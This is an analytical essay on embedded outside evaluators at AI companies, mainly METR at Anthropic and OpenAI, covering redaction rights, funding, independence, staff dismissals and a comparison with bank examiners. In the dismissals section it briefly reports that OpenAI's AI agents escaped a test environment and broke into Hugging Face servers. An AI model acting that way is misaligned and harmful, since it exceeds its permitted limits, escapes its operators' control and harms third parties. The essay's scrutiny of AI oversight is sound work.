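METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was more hesitant in a private version, where it put its central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

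METR also disagreed openly with its host about a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably not have raised this. But disagreeing will be harder when a finding would delay a release, and METR had been on site for less than three months. Beim's interviewee saw capture at a bank after only three weeks, but signs of capture that a colleague notices may take years to appear in published findings.

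#### Publication and redaction

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. According to EconoTimes, it can require METR to remove information in categories defined in advance, and it decides what falls into them. The categories may not restrict Anthropic much. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company could redact any non-public information for the assessment that ended in October. That assessment may have used older terms because it started before the announcement.

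Anthropic used the right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions freely. The company said it was protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That worry is legitimate, and it may be sincere at a company whose leaders want to slow the race. But a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason, and readers cannot tell the difference.

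The redactions are less damaging because METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether its findings depended heavily on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. An evaluator who interprets ambiguous data alongside the company's researchers could easily adopt their interpretation. The obvious check is a second group of outsiders, who would also need access to the redacted material.

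#### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic could take away any authority it has. METR also acknowledges close ties to the industry. Some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those people. An accountant with comparable ties to a company might have to decline to audit it. Anthropic's own rule on reviewers' relationships would not cover such friendships.

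Gyges made this charge in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic. That publication counts somewhat against the charge, but the point about authority still stands. An OCC examiner can invoke the law if a bank locks them out, while METR could only tell the public if Anthropic ended the arrangement. That disclosure would embarrass Anthropic most just after it had promised the access.

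Money is less of a problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could afford to lose Anthropic as a host. But it could not easily replace the access that makes its reports worth reading.

Embedding evaluators also creates more insiders. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public AI models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Six people with access like that of Anthropic's risk teams are a more valuable target than a key to public models.

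### Accenture and the question of who pays

Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic funds the work directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. In the same announcement, Anthropic conceded that the money should come from a pooled fund or a government, neither of which is yet available for this purpose. A month later it wrote that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially. Accenture does not appear to fully meet the second condition.

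*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that supports Anthropic's preference for pooled money. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In the experiment, some randomly selected factories were instead assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and had their measurements randomly checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't isolate the effect of the pooled money. Pollution measurements are also easier to check than judgments about an AI model.

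Anthropic has set itself a target of December 15, 2026 for a proposal on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models before release, according to its *strengthening safety with external testing*. Those testers examined the models, but an embedded assessor can also examine the company building them.

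In mid-November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Agreeing on a scope is a sensible way to use specialists, but it means the company also knows which subjects each assessor is not examining, much as the guards at Y-12 knew from advance notice which wall to defend.

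A blind spot or a fondness for particular managers is less likely to affect all four organisations than to affect one. The benefit is smaller if they examine different subjects, because each subject then still has only one inspector. METR is present at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare them as no employee of either could, but any habit of thought that misleads it at one company may also mislead it at the other.

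### The dismissals at OpenAI

Six weeks before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that involved METR. In July, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into servers at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

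The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on October 1. OpenAI told the newspaper that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On October 9 the company called it a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It has not said publicly what information was involved.

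The researchers give a different account. Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that Korbak said the company fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three said that Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. Less is publicly known about Wang's role.

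Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can be right to talk to an evaluator and still send something the rules forbid. Employers often cannot discuss dismissals in detail, and the details here may be confidential. As with Segarra, the employer attributes the dismissals to conduct and the employees attribute them to their findings or their cause, but Segarra had recordings.

OpenAI did not end its relationship with METR, which it named in November as one of four assessors, but the dismissals may still make the assessors' work harder. Unlike bank examiners, who can demand documents, METR depends on employees willing to explain where to look. After October, a cautious employee might send every question to a manager or lawyer first. The researchers said they feared the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because staff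 cannot learn what is allowed from a case whose facts are secret. A written rule on what employees may tell an assessor without permission would reduce the problem with few drawbacks.

### Auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose voluntary commitments include working with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before anyone has settled what they should check.

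AI auditors also lack established methods. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, calls the science of measuring loss-of-control risk nascent. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught the models to do well on those tests. Bank examiners can check capital ratios and loan files. Until AI auditors have something comparable, their conclusions will rest largely on judgement, which friendly contact can influence more easily than it can a ratio. Cotra would rather companies publish more of the underlying evidence than have the public rely on experts' opinions about it.

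An internal safety team knows the company best, but its members answer to the company's managers, own its stock and share its mission. The team is useful mainly for catching mistakes and for giving an outside auditor someone to question. It is unclear whether the accord protects team members who tell an auditor something their employer would rather keep private.

### Which bank safeguards the AI companies have

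| Safeguard | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host cannot end their access | Present | Absent | Probably absent |
| Broad access to internal information | Present, backed by law | Present, by agreement | Limited to an agreed scope |
| Power to order changes | Present, through their agency | Absent | Absent |
| No pay that the host can withhold | Present | Present | Unclear |
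| The host cannot edit the findings | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Limit on time in one post | About five years for team leaders | Unclear | Unclear |
| Waiting period before joining the host | One year for senior examiners | Unclear | Unclear |
| Published findings | Mostly absent | Present, with redactions | Present, with redactions |

Unlike a bank examiner, METR has the advantage of being able to publish its findings. Beim's interviewees described findings that weakened as they passed up through the New York Fed, and outsiders had no way to notice. METR published its disagreement with Anthropic on its website within a week of the assessment's end. But publicity works only if someone reacts, and no regulator has to act on what METR writes.

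At this stage, evaluators' inability to order changes matters less than the company's power to end their access. An evaluator who can only report is still useful, but one who has to keep the company's goodwill will worry, as Silva's team did, about how a question will sound. A fixed-term contract that the company could not end early without publicly stating its reasons would help a good deal, without any new law.

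Limits on how long evaluators stay in one post are less urgent. METR's staff are still learning how Anthropic works, and the evidence from the closed OCC offices suggests that moving them too soon would be a mistake. A waiting period before evaluators can join a company they have evaluated is more urgent, because AI companies recruit from the small group of people who evaluate them, and an evaluator who hopes to be hired has a reason to be agreeable.
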